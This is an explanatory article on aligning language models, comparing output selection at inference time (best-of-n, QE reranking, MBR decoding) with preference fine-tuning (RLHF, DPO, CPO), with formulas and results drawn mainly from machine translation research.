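# Selecting outputs at inference time versus preference fine-tuning for aligning language models

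## What are the two ways to align a model's outputs with a reward?

Aligning a language model means bringing its outputs closer to what people want. Given a way to score outputs, there are two ways to do this. Inference-time selection leaves the model unchanged. It has the model produce several outputs for one input, a scorer rates them, and the user gets the highest-rated one. Best-of-n sampling, reranking and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding are all forms of selection. Preference fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that the kinds of outputs that score well become more likely. Its methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and simpler ones such as direct preference optimization (DPO) and contrastive preference optimization (CPO). Selection needs extra compute every time the model is used, while fine-tuning needs it mostly once, beforehand.

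Much of the evidence on how the two compare comes from machine translation, because the field already had automatic metrics that predict human ratings fairly well and professional translators can check the results. Both are in use at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which runs a shared task in which teams translate the same test texts. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a method in which a model revises its own translation several times and a language model acting as judge then picks among the versions. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation.

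### From a distribution to one text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of a whole output $y$ for an input $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. The model therefore defines a distribution over outputs, and a decoding procedure must choose one.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial outputs and extends each one, so it can find some probable sentences that begin with less probable tokens. Both methods try to find the most probable output. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, usually after excluding the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability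 reaches a threshold p.

Selecting among a model's outputs with a scorer can help because the most probable output is not reliably the best. Selection also needs candidates that differ from one another, but producing varied candidates can lower their quality. Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, found that sampled translations generally scored below those from beam search. They used beam search during reinforcement learning and fairly restrictive sampling to draw 100 candidates per sentence for selection.

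### Where the scores come from

The classic scorer is a reward model that researchers train on human comparisons. People see two outputs for the same prompt and say which is better. The usual assumption about these choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use in this form:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

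Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of output $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and as the gap grows, the probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred approaches 1. Training adjusts $r$ to make the observed choices as likely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. This doesn't matter for selection, which only compares outputs for the same prompt.

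An LLM judge is a cheaper scorer. It is a general-purpose language model prompted to compare outputs or rate a single one. Rafailov and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge of summaries. When it compared summaries from DPO with those from a standard reinforcement learning method, it agreed with human raters 67 or 70 percent of the time, depending on the prompt, while the humans agreed with each other 65 percent of the time. With the simpler prompt, however, GPT-4 picked longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

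Translation has a third kind of reward, the automatic metric. Lexical metrics measure overlap with a human reference translation, so a correct translation in different words loses points. BLEU counts shared words and word sequences, while chrF counts shared character sequences. Learned metrics such as BLEURT, COMET and MetricX are neural networks that predict a human rating. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) trained COMET on three types of human judgement, with both the source sentence and a reference as input. Other learned metrics use only the source and the translation. This is called quality estimation (QE), and it is important here because a sentence that a user has just typed has no reference translation. MBR decoding instead uses the model's other candidates as references.

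Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* how they built a learned metric. They took Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and replaced its text output with a layer that produces one number. They first trained it on ratings from 0 to 100, which came mostly from non-experts but covered nearly 50 language pairs, and then mixed in error annotations by professionals, which exist for only a few pairs. They also added synthetic examples of bad translations that are rare in real data, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source.

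On validation data from 2024, MetricX-25, given reference translations, ordered translations of individual segments as human raters did (ties included) for 55 percent of pairs in English–German, 58 percent in Japanese–Chinese and 69 percent in English–Spanish. Its accuracy in ranking whole systems, by a related measure, was 77 to 92 percent. Metrics owe their reputation largely to how well they rank systems, but selecting outputs depends on how well they rank translations of individual segments. Similarly, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, found that large language models were strong at ranking systems, while reference-based baseline metrics did better on single segments.

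### What professional translators mark

The human standard behind much of this is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in the version that Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) developed for general translation in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. A professional translator reads each segment in the context of its document, highlights every error, up to five, and gives each one a category and a severity. A major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment too garbled to annotate scores 25. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst), and a segment with one major and two minor errors scores 7. The weight of 5 for major errors was a judgement call. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and kept the one that best combined stable rankings with the power to tell systems apart.

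When Freitag and colleagues used MQM to re-rate ten English–German translations from 2020, the three human translations came first, at 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41 points (lower is better), ahead of the best machine system at 2.02. WMT's original evaluation had ranked one of the human translations last. They also found that some automatic metrics agreed with MQM more closely than crowd workers did, which is part of the case for using metrics as rewards. MQM ratings are still noisy. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement between raters of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, which is better than other protocols achieve.

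### One scorer in three places

A scorer can be used before training, during it, or after the model has generated its outputs. Ramos and colleagues tried all three with a T5 translation model and the COMET family of metrics. They filtered the training data by scoring every sentence pair with the reference-free COMET-QE and keeping only the best, about 500,000 of 4.5 million pairs for English–German. During reinforcement learning, they used a metric's scores for the model's translations as the reward. After generation, they used a metric to rerank the candidate translations and choose one.

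In one of the two large-data settings, filtering raised the COMET score from 84.4 to 85.5, and reinforcement learning with COMET-QE as the reward raised it to 86.7. BLEURT, a learned metric outside the COMET family, rose from 74.7 to 75.9 with filtering but did not change with reinforcement learning. BLEU rose by about half a point at each step. Part of the COMET gain from reinforcement learning may well come from what COMET and COMET-QE have in common, rather than from better translations. It is hard to say how much, and the same doubt applies to most results based only on metrics.

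### The training objectives

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes given target outputs more likely, and the quality of those targets limits how good its results can be. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* that this limit is lower than people assume. In translation into English, their 13-billion-parameter model's output scored higher than the human reference 73 percent of the time on one reference-free metric and 60 percent of the time on another.

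RLHF drops the fixed target and maximizes the score directly, with a penalty for straying:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$. The first term is its average reward when it answers prompts $x$ from a collection $\mathcal{D}$ with its own outputs $y$. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it was before this stage. KL divergence, here in nats, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because the model being trained can otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring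 answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes much of the research on RLHF as a question of how to use a "KL budget". Because text is made of discrete tokens, ordinary gradient descent cannot differentiate through the sampling step, so researchers typically use a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO).

The best possible solution has a simple form:

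$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Each output keeps its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales everything so that the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues saw that one can avoid it. Solve the equation for the reward, and $r(x,y)$ becomes $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula, where only the difference between two rewards counts, and the awkward term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

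$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The chosen output is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The implicit reward $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ compares an output's probability under the current model with its probability under the reference policy. The loss falls as the chosen output's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected output's. Pairs in which the rejected output has the higher implicit reward get the most weight in each update. Training doesn't require a separate reward model or new samples.

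In translation, that last point needs qualifying, because the preference pairs usually come from a metric. Direct Quality Optimization, a method in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, is DPO with a quality estimation model in place of human preferences, so it still uses a scorer, but at the labelling step.

CPO simplifies further. DPO has to hold two models in memory and run both, so Xu and colleagues treat $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as uniform, which makes it cancel, and add an SFT term:

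$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

The first part of the loss widens the gap between chosen and rejected outputs. The second raises the probability of the chosen output, which keeps the model near the preferred data, but no term explicitly keeps it close to its starting point. For each source sentence, the researchers used two reference-free metrics to score three translations (the human reference, one from GPT-4 and one from their own model). The highest-scoring translation became the chosen output and the lowest became the rejected one. About 22,000 sentence pairs were enough for training, which updated 0.1 percent of the parameters.

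### A short history

Both routes are older than large language models. Statistical translation systems of the early 2000s could output a list of their n best hypotheses, which a second model with richer information could rerank. *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues, 2024) traces MBR decoding in translation to papers by Kumar and Byrne from 2002 and 2004. Work on training systems against an evaluation metric goes back about as far. The scorer changed around 2022, when researchers replaced word-overlap metrics with learned ones.

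Learning from human feedback developed separately, in work on agents. Lambert traces it from early systems in which people scored an agent's actions, through a 2017 paper on Atari games, to a 2019 paper that fine-tuned language models on human preferences and established much of today's vocabulary, and then to InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022. Selection appears in this literature as a baseline. Rafailov and colleagues compared their method with best-of-n, which they called high-performing but impractical because every query needs n outputs. On dialogue, where the PPO-trained model they tested did no better than its base model, they used the best of 128 samples as a rough proxy for how well PPO could perform.

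### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of the two methods must use the same scorer, compute and base model. If the scorers differ, the experiment compares two metrics. Compute should include both the training run and the extra candidates generated at every use. Keeping the base model the same is harder than it looks, because a model trained on GPT-4's translations gains something it could not get by selecting among its own outputs. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues repeated CPO training without GPT-4's translations, the gain on the target metric for translation into English fell from 2.15 points to 1.01.

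The outcome then needs a measure that neither side has optimized, which is hard to find. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking may favour systems that rerank. Averaging several learned metrics only partly reduces this bias, because the metrics correlate with one another and some teams had already used the organizers' LLM judge as a reward. For English to Egyptian Arabic, all three trained metrics scored a 7-billion-parameter system called Shy-hunyuan-MT well above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while both LLM judges scored Gemini higher. The scores alone cannot settle which group is right. WMT bases its official ranking on human ratings, and WMT (2026) kept human evaluation for this year's systems.

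## How do best-of-n, reranking and MBR decoding pick an output?

Selecting among a model's outputs can help only when the most probable one is not the best. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that a translation model's most probable output is often poor and that the same distribution contains better translations. MAP (maximum a posteriori) decoding searches for the single most probable output, the mode of the distribution.

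### Why the most probable output is often poor

Eikema and Aziz trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala. They drew 1,000 translations per sentence by ancestral sampling, which draws each token from the model's full distribution. On test data, the distinct translations among the 1,000 samples together held on average only 7 to 9 percent of the total probability for the German pair, and less than 1 percent for the Nepali and Sinhala pairs, which have little training data. The samples included the beam search output for fewer than half of the sentences in the German pair and fewer than one in ten in the other two.

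In a distribution this flat, the most probable output can be a strange one. A translation's probability is a product with one factor per token, so a good 30-token translation whose tokens each have probability 0.8 has a probability of about 0.12 percent. An empty output has only one factor, the probability of stopping immediately, and if that is 0.2 percent, the empty output is more probable than the good translation. Stahlberg and Byrne found in 2019 that the most probable output of a translation model is often the empty string. This also helps explain the "beam search curse", in which translations get worse past a certain point as beam search gets better at finding probable ones.

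Eikema and Aziz concluded that the problem is largely the search for the mode, and that the distribution itself is fairly sound. Their samples were almost never empty, and resembled human translations more closely than beam search outputs did in length and word statistics. A typical sample was still worse than the beam search output, scoring 22.4 against 28.6 on METEOR, an older metric that matches words with a reference. But when they used the reference to pick the best of 30 samples, the score rose to 32.0. The samples therefore included better translations than beam search found, but a method was still needed to pick them out without a reference. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) also supports judging the whole distribution, but examines what causes bad modes and whether methods that seek the mode can still be useful.

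Those models were small by today's standards, but probability is also a weak guide to quality in larger ones. Lyu, Kamigaito and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Power of Source*, drew 128 English–German translations per sentence from TowerInstruct-13B, a language model specialized in translation. The most probable translation scored 86.4 on the learned metric XCOMET, while the one that a QE metric rated highest scored 88.8. XCOMET is related to that QE metric, so metric bias may explain some of the difference.

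### Scoring each candidate on its own

The simplest rule is best-of-n sampling, which returns the candidate that a reward model $r$ scores highest:

$$\hat{y}_{\mathrm{BoN}} = \arg\max_{y \in C}\; r(x,y), \qquad C = \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}, \quad y_i \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$$

QE reranking is the same algorithm with a quality estimation metric as $r$. Each score depends only on the source and the candidate, so adding a candidate to the pool never changes the scores of the others. The model's own probabilities affect only which candidates enter the pool.

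One can also combine several scorers. Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, call the single-metric version a fixed reranker and compare it with a tuned one, which maximizes a weighted sum:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k f_k(x,y)$$

The reranker's features $f_k$ were four QE metrics and the model's log-probability. The weights $w_k$ were tuned on a validation set, where references exist, to maximize a reference-based metric such as COMET. The tuned reranker needs no reference when it runs, but it tends to favour outputs that score well on that metric.

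### Scoring candidates against one another

MBR decoding comes from decision theory, which says to choose the action with the highest expected utility. Here the action is a translation $h$, and the utility metric $u(h,r)$ measures how good $h$ is if $r$ is the right answer. Since a sentence has many right answers, the ideal choice maximizes the average utility over all the translations that people might write:

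$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P_{\mathrm{human}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[u(h,r)\big]$$

Nobody knows $P_{\mathrm{human}}$, so MBR decoding puts the model's own distribution in its place. Averaging over every text that the model could produce is impossible too, and a Monte Carlo estimate, which is an average over random samples, replaces the exact expectation:

$$\hat{y}_{\mathrm{MBR}} = \arg\max_{h \in C}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} u(h, y_j), \qquad y_j \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$$

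The samples $y_j$ are the pseudo-references. Most implementations use the same pool for candidates and pseudo-references, comparing each candidate with all the others. The number of comparisons therefore grows with the square of the pool size, whereas reranking needs only one score per candidate. Eikema and Aziz tried this with 30 samples and METEOR as the utility metric, and scored 28.8, about the same as beam search. MBR did better than beam search for the low-resource languages and worse for German.

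The utility metric determines what counts as agreement. Eikema and Aziz (2021) point out in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* that if $u$ is 1 for an identical text and 0 for anything else, a candidate's expected utility is its probability, and MBR decoding becomes a search for the mode. On this view, the problem with the mode is that a translation gets no credit for the probability of its paraphrases. For maths problems, a utility that compares only the final answers yields majority voting, known in language model research as self-consistency.

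### One pool, two choices

Suppose a model produces four candidate translations, A to D. The table gives a QE score for each and the utility of each pair. To keep the arithmetic simple, the utilities are the same in both directions, and the means exclude each candidate's comparison with itself.

| Candidate | QE score | Utility with A | Utility with B | Utility with C | Utility with D | Mean utility |
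|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | – | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.9 | – | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.8 | 0.7 | – | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.40 |

QE reranking returns D, which has the highest score. MBR decoding ranks D last and returns A, which is closest to the rest of the pool.

Either choice could be right. The source might be the German idiom *Er hat ins Gras gebissen*, literally "he bit into the grass", which means that he died. If A, B and C are literal renderings and D is "He died", only D is correct, and a QE metric that handles the idiom correctly will rank it first. But if A, B and C are sound translations of an ordinary sentence, and D reads more smoothly but adds a detail that the source doesn't contain, a QE metric that overrates fluent text may still rank D first, and the consensus would be the safer choice. The numbers in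 the table are consistent with both cases. The better choice depends on whether the QE metric or the model's majority is more reliable on sentences of this kind.

The comparisons by Lyu and colleagues fit this reading fairly well. With models trained on about 400,000 sentence pairs, whose samples make poor pseudo-references, QE reranking beat MBR decoding by 1.8 XCOMET points for English–German and 4.0 for English–Russian. With models trained on over 50 million pairs, the lead shrank to 0.7 and 1.3 points. With TowerInstruct-13B, MBR scored slightly higher for English–German (89.2 against 88.8) and slightly lower for Chinese–English.

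Whether MBR decoding picks A also depends on the other candidates in the pool. If we add two near-copies of D, each with a utility of 0.9 with D and 0.4 with A, B and C, D's mean utility rises to 0.60 and A's falls to 0.58, so MBR decoding returns D instead.

### What averaging corrects, and what it can't

A utility metric makes mistakes, and some of them depend on the pseudo-reference. One pseudo-reference happens to share a candidate's unusual wording and makes it look too good, while another phrases the same content differently and makes it look too bad. Averaging lets such errors cancel. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, describe MBR decoding as an ensemble, in which each pseudo-reference acts as a separate judge of quality, and apply a standard result about ensembles. For one candidate with true quality $q$, scores $u_1,\dots,u_m$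 from the pseudo-references and average score $\bar{u}$:

$$(\bar{u}-q)^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(u_j-q)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(u_j-\bar{u})^2$$

The left side is the squared error of the averaged score. The first term on the right, called bias, is the average squared error of the individual scores. The second, called diversity, is the spread of those scores. It is subtracted, so averaging reduces the error only to the extent that the scores differ. If the true quality is 0.7 and two pseudo-references give 0.9 and 0.5, each score is off by 0.2, but the average is exactly right. If both give 0.9, the average is also off by 0.2.

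Near-duplicate pseudo-references therefore add computation but little else. In experiments by Kamigaito and colleagues, which used the same metric for selection and evaluation, increasing the number of pseudo-references from 4 to 8 raised the COMET score for English–German translation from 85.7 to 85.9, and increasing it to 64 gave no further gain. On one image captioning dataset, the score kept rising, from 42.9 with 4 pseudo-references to 48.6 with 64. Perhaps captions of one picture differ more from each other than translations of one sentence do.

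Averaging over more pseudo-references does not remove errors that the metric makes with all of them, such as overlooking wrong numbers. Kamigaito and colleagues tried to rely less on a single version of the metric by training eight versions of COMET from different random starting points and averaging over those as well. With 64 pseudo-references, this raised the English–German score from 85.9 to 86.1. The eight versions were trained on the same data, so they probably make most of the same errors.

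The candidates can also share a mistake. For example, 80 percent of a model's samples might misread the same word. If two samples that both misread it or both read it correctly have a utility of 0.9, and a mixed pair has 0.6, then in a large pool a candidate with the error averages 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, and a correct one averages 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. MBR decoding therefore picks a candidate with the error, and drawing more samples makes that outcome more certain.

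Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give this a formal basis. They bound the regret, meaning the utility (averaged over human translations) that is lost by returning the MBR output from $n$ samples and not the ideal one. With probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_n \;\le\; 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; \frac{36\sqrt{d\log d}}{n} \;+\; 2\,W(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}, P_{\mathrm{human}})$$

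The first two terms come from using a finite sample, and they shrink as $n$ grows. Halving the leading term takes four times as many samples. In the last term, $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn the model's distribution into the human one. That term doesn't contain $n$, so more sampling doesn't reduce it. In a related bound, errors in the utility metric also leave a term that more sampling doesn't reduce.

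The proof assumes that the utility is an inner product of two text embeddings ($d$-dimensional vectors that represent the texts). That holds for some similarity measures but not for COMET or MetricX, which translation researchers mostly use. For those metrics, the bound only suggests how MBR behaves, but the shared-mistake example doesn't depend on the bound. Selecting with a QE metric that detects the misread word could still avoid the mistake, provided that at least one candidate translates the word correctly.

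### Making the pool

Both methods can return only what is in the pool, so the pool should contain at least one excellent candidate and few bad ones. Finding an excellent candidate takes variety, but the scorer may overrate a bad candidate, which in MBR decoding also serves as a bad pseudo-reference. The usual way to control variety is the temperature $\tau$. Before drawing each token, the sampler raises every token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales. If one token is twice as probable as another, the ratio becomes 4 to 1 at $\tau = 0.5$ and about 1.4 to 1 at $\tau = 2$, so raising the temperature makes the outputs more varied but riskier.

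The risk in ancestral sampling comes from the many tokens with low probability. Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023), in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, show one position in an English–German translation where only five of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary had a probability above 2 percent. The other tokens, nearly all unsuitable, had a combined probability of 21.4 percent. Ancestral sampling would pick one of them about one time in five at that position, and it draws a new token at every position in the sentence.

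Top-k and nucleus sampling trim the tail imperfectly. A fixed k keeps too many tokens where the model is sure and too few where it isn't. Nucleus sampling, in another of their examples, had to admit almost 400 tokens to cover 90 percent of the probability. Epsilon sampling, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead sets a floor for each token:

$$P(y_t) \;\propto\; \begin{cases} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\tau} & \text{if } \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \ge \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

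Epsilon sampling applies its floor to the model's original probability, so a high temperature spreads the samples among plausible tokens without readmitting implausible ones. At $\tau = 2$ with 1,024 samples, MBR decoding scored about 0.80 on BLEURT with epsilon sampling at $\epsilon = 0.02$, compared with 0.70 with nucleus sampling, 0.65 with top-k and 0.45 with ancestral sampling. However, BLEURT was also the utility metric, and professional translators preferred the output at $\tau = 1$. In a few translations that Freitag and colleagues examined closely, every major error the translators marked contained at least one token below the 2 percent floor.

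The best sampling temperature depends on the number of candidates. With few candidates, Freitag and colleagues got better BLEURT scores from a low temperature, because each candidate has to be decent. With many, higher temperatures did better for most sampling methods, because the scorer can discard bad candidates and keep an unusually good one. They didn't remove duplicates, so a translation the model gives high probability appears several times in the pool and counts each time as a pseudo-reference. This is how its probability affects the average.

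Candidates and pseudo-references can come from different sources. Eikema and Aziz (2021) built candidate pools with nucleus sampling or beam search, which produce more promising translations, but kept ancestral samples as pseudo-references because only those give an unbiased estimate of expected utility under the model. Freitag and colleagues used epsilon samples for both, which biases the estimate, yet human raters preferred the results to those of MBR with ancestral samples. These findings are compatible because the goal of MBR decoding is high expected utility under the distribution of human translations, which the model probably approximates better without its unreliable tail.

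Eikema and Aziz found that results improved steadily as they enlarged the pool from 30 to 405 ancestral samples, with no equivalent of the beam search curse. Their utility metric was BEER, a trained, non-neural metric, and BLEU scores also rose. These results don't establish how far this holds under stronger optimization against learned metrics.

The right number of candidates also varies by sentence. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) used epsilon sampling to draw 1,024 candidate translations for each of 960 English sentences, then measured how the COMET score of the selected translation rose with the number of candidates. With the translation model TowerPlus-2B, about 60 percent of sentences had reached 95 percent of their total gain by 128 candidates, and the rest were still improving.

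They also looked for signs that would tell the two groups apart in advance. The model's uncertainty while producing a single greedy translation correlated at 0.57 to 0.69 with a sentence's total gain from MBR decoding, depending on the model, but at only 0.13 to 0.23 with the number of candidates needed to reach that gain. Uncertainty can therefore roughly predict which sentences will benefit from a larger pool, but it is a poor guide to how large the pool should be. The correlation with total gain is somewhat inflated because COMET both guided the MBR selection and measured its gain. It was 0.35 to 0.43 with QE reranking, where a different metric made the selection.

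### Three variants

The simplest way to improve MBR decoding is to filter the candidates first. Fernandes and colleagues rank a large pool with the tuned reranker, then run MBR decoding on only the best candidates. This reduces the number of comparisons and removes weak translations both as possible outputs and as references for scoring the others. In the four-candidate example, keeping the top three by QE score eliminates C and leaves A and B tied at 0.65, with D still last at 0.40, so filtering doesn't turn MBR decoding into reranking. When most candidates share a mistake, however, filtering can remove their majority if the QE metric detects the mistake and screens out most of the candidates that contain it.

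The screening metric can be crude when the only aim is to save computation. Eikema and Aziz cut 405 candidates to 50 by simple word overlap before applying BEER. With about the same amount of computation, this gained 0.4 to 1.1 BEER points over comparing all 405 with only 13 pseudo-references each. Choosing better pseudo-references helps less reliably. Lyu and colleagues kept every candidate but used only the 17 pseudo-references with the highest QE scores. This slightly raised XCOMET scores for their conventional models (from 85.7 to 85.9 for English–German with the larger training set) but slightly lowered them for TowerInstruct-13B (from 89.2 to 88.8), presumably because its average sample was already good enough.

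Source-based MBR, which Lyu and colleagues proposed, repairs a weakness of QE reranking. They suspect that QE metrics react too strongly to the exact wording of the source, so that a candidate may score well because of an accident of phrasing. Their remedy is to paraphrase the source $K-1$ times, score each candidate against the original and all the paraphrases, and take the average:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in C}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{QE}(x_k, h)$$

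With $K = 1$ this is ordinary QE reranking. The averaging works as in MBR decoding, except that the scores being averaged are computed with different versions of the source. With 16 paraphrases, the XCOMET score for English–German rose from 86.5 to 86.7 for the conventional model with more training data and from 88.8 to 89.5 for TowerInstruct-13B. Scores on MetricX, which comes from a different family of metrics, also improved.

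As Lyu and colleagues added paraphrases of the source, the selected translations scored lower on average against the original. This would be expected if plain reranking had been picking translations that scored well because of the original's particular wording. But the paraphrases may also favour what another research group has called "universal translations", texts that a metric scores highly regardless of the source. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but had no human ratings to rule it out. Their method is also much slower than QE reranking. A version that made the extra sources by translating a candidate back into the source language did worse than plain QE reranking with the conventional models.

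Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, start from a different complaint. Many metrics are asymmetric: the BLEU score of text 1 against text 2 differs from that of text 2 against text 1, and ordinary MBR decoding uses only one direction. They split the score into four parts with adjustable weights:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in C}\; \sum_{r} \sqrt{P(r \mid h)^{\alpha}\, P(h)^{\beta}\, P(h \mid r)^{\gamma}\, P(r)^{\delta}}$$

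These "probabilities" are utilities rescaled to sum to one and don't come from the language model. $P(h \mid r)$ is the usual comparison of a candidate with a pseudo-reference, and $P(r \mid h)$ is the reverse comparison. The priors $P(h)$ and $P(r)$ measure how well a text agrees with the whole pool. Sakai and colleagues identify ordinary MBR with the weights $(\alpha,\beta,\gamma,\delta) = (0,0,1,1)$, though strictly this requires dropping the square root, because taking roots before summing can change the ranking.

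Sakai and colleagues tried many combinations of weights on 12 translation test sets, with BLEU, chrF, COMET and BERTScore (a measure of similarity between word embeddings) as utilities. More weight on the reverse comparison lowered the scores for BLEU and chrF, mostly lowered them for COMET, and raised them for BERTScore. BERTScore gives the same result in both directions, so its gain can't come from correcting asymmetry, which is what the method was designed to do. The gain must come from the rescaling or the weighting itself. More weight on $P(r)$, which makes typical pseudo-references count for more, helped with BLEU and BERTScore and had mixed effects with chrF and COMET. When they applied the best weights from the 2022 English–German test set to the 2023 one, the chrF score rose from 50.05 to 50.18.

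## How far does selection move a model's outputs compared with training?

Best-of-n leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the selected outputs follow a different distribution, in which good outputs are more common. That distribution has an exact formula, so the distance selection moves outputs from the reference policy can be measured and compared with the distance training moves them. The usual measure is KL divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is because a small divergence implies that the model largely keeps the abilities it had before.

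### Selection as reweighting by rank

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derived the formula in order to train models to imitate best-of-n. Suppose that no two outputs for a prompt have the same reward, or that a fixed rule breaks ties. For an output $y$, let $p_{\le}(y)$ be the probability that one draw from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ scores no higher than $y$, and $p_{<}(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns $y$ when none of the $n$ draws scores higher and at least one of them is $y$ itself. The probability that none scores higher is $p_{\le}(y)^n$. From this we subtract the probability that all $n$ score strictly lower, because then $y$ is not in the pool:

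$$\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}(y) = p_{\le}(y)^n - p_{<}(y)^n$$

The difference $p_{\le}(y) - p_{<}(y)$ is the probability of drawing $y$ once, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. Factoring it out gives the form in which Sessa and colleagues state their theorem:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\;\cdot\; p_{\le}(y)^{\,n-1} \;\cdot\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{p_{<}(y)}{p_{\le}(y)}\right]^{i-1}$$

Best-of-n therefore multiplies each output's original probability by two numbers. The first, $p_{\le}(y)^{n-1}$, depends on the share of the model's draws that the output equals or beats. If that share is half, the number is 1/8 with $n = 4$ and about 1/33,000 with $n = 16$. The second number, the sum, corrects for repeated draws. It is 1 for the worst output and close to $n$ for a good output so improbable that the pool is unlikely to contain it twice.

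Most long texts are that improbable, so their multiplier is close to $n\,p_{\le}(y)^{n-1}$. The best outputs become about $n$ times as probable, and those below a certain rank become less probable. The top 37 percent become more probable when $n = 4$, but only the top 17 percent do when $n = 16$.

The theorem covers QE reranking but not MBR decoding, where a candidate's score depends on the rest of the pool.

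### The KL and win-rate formulas

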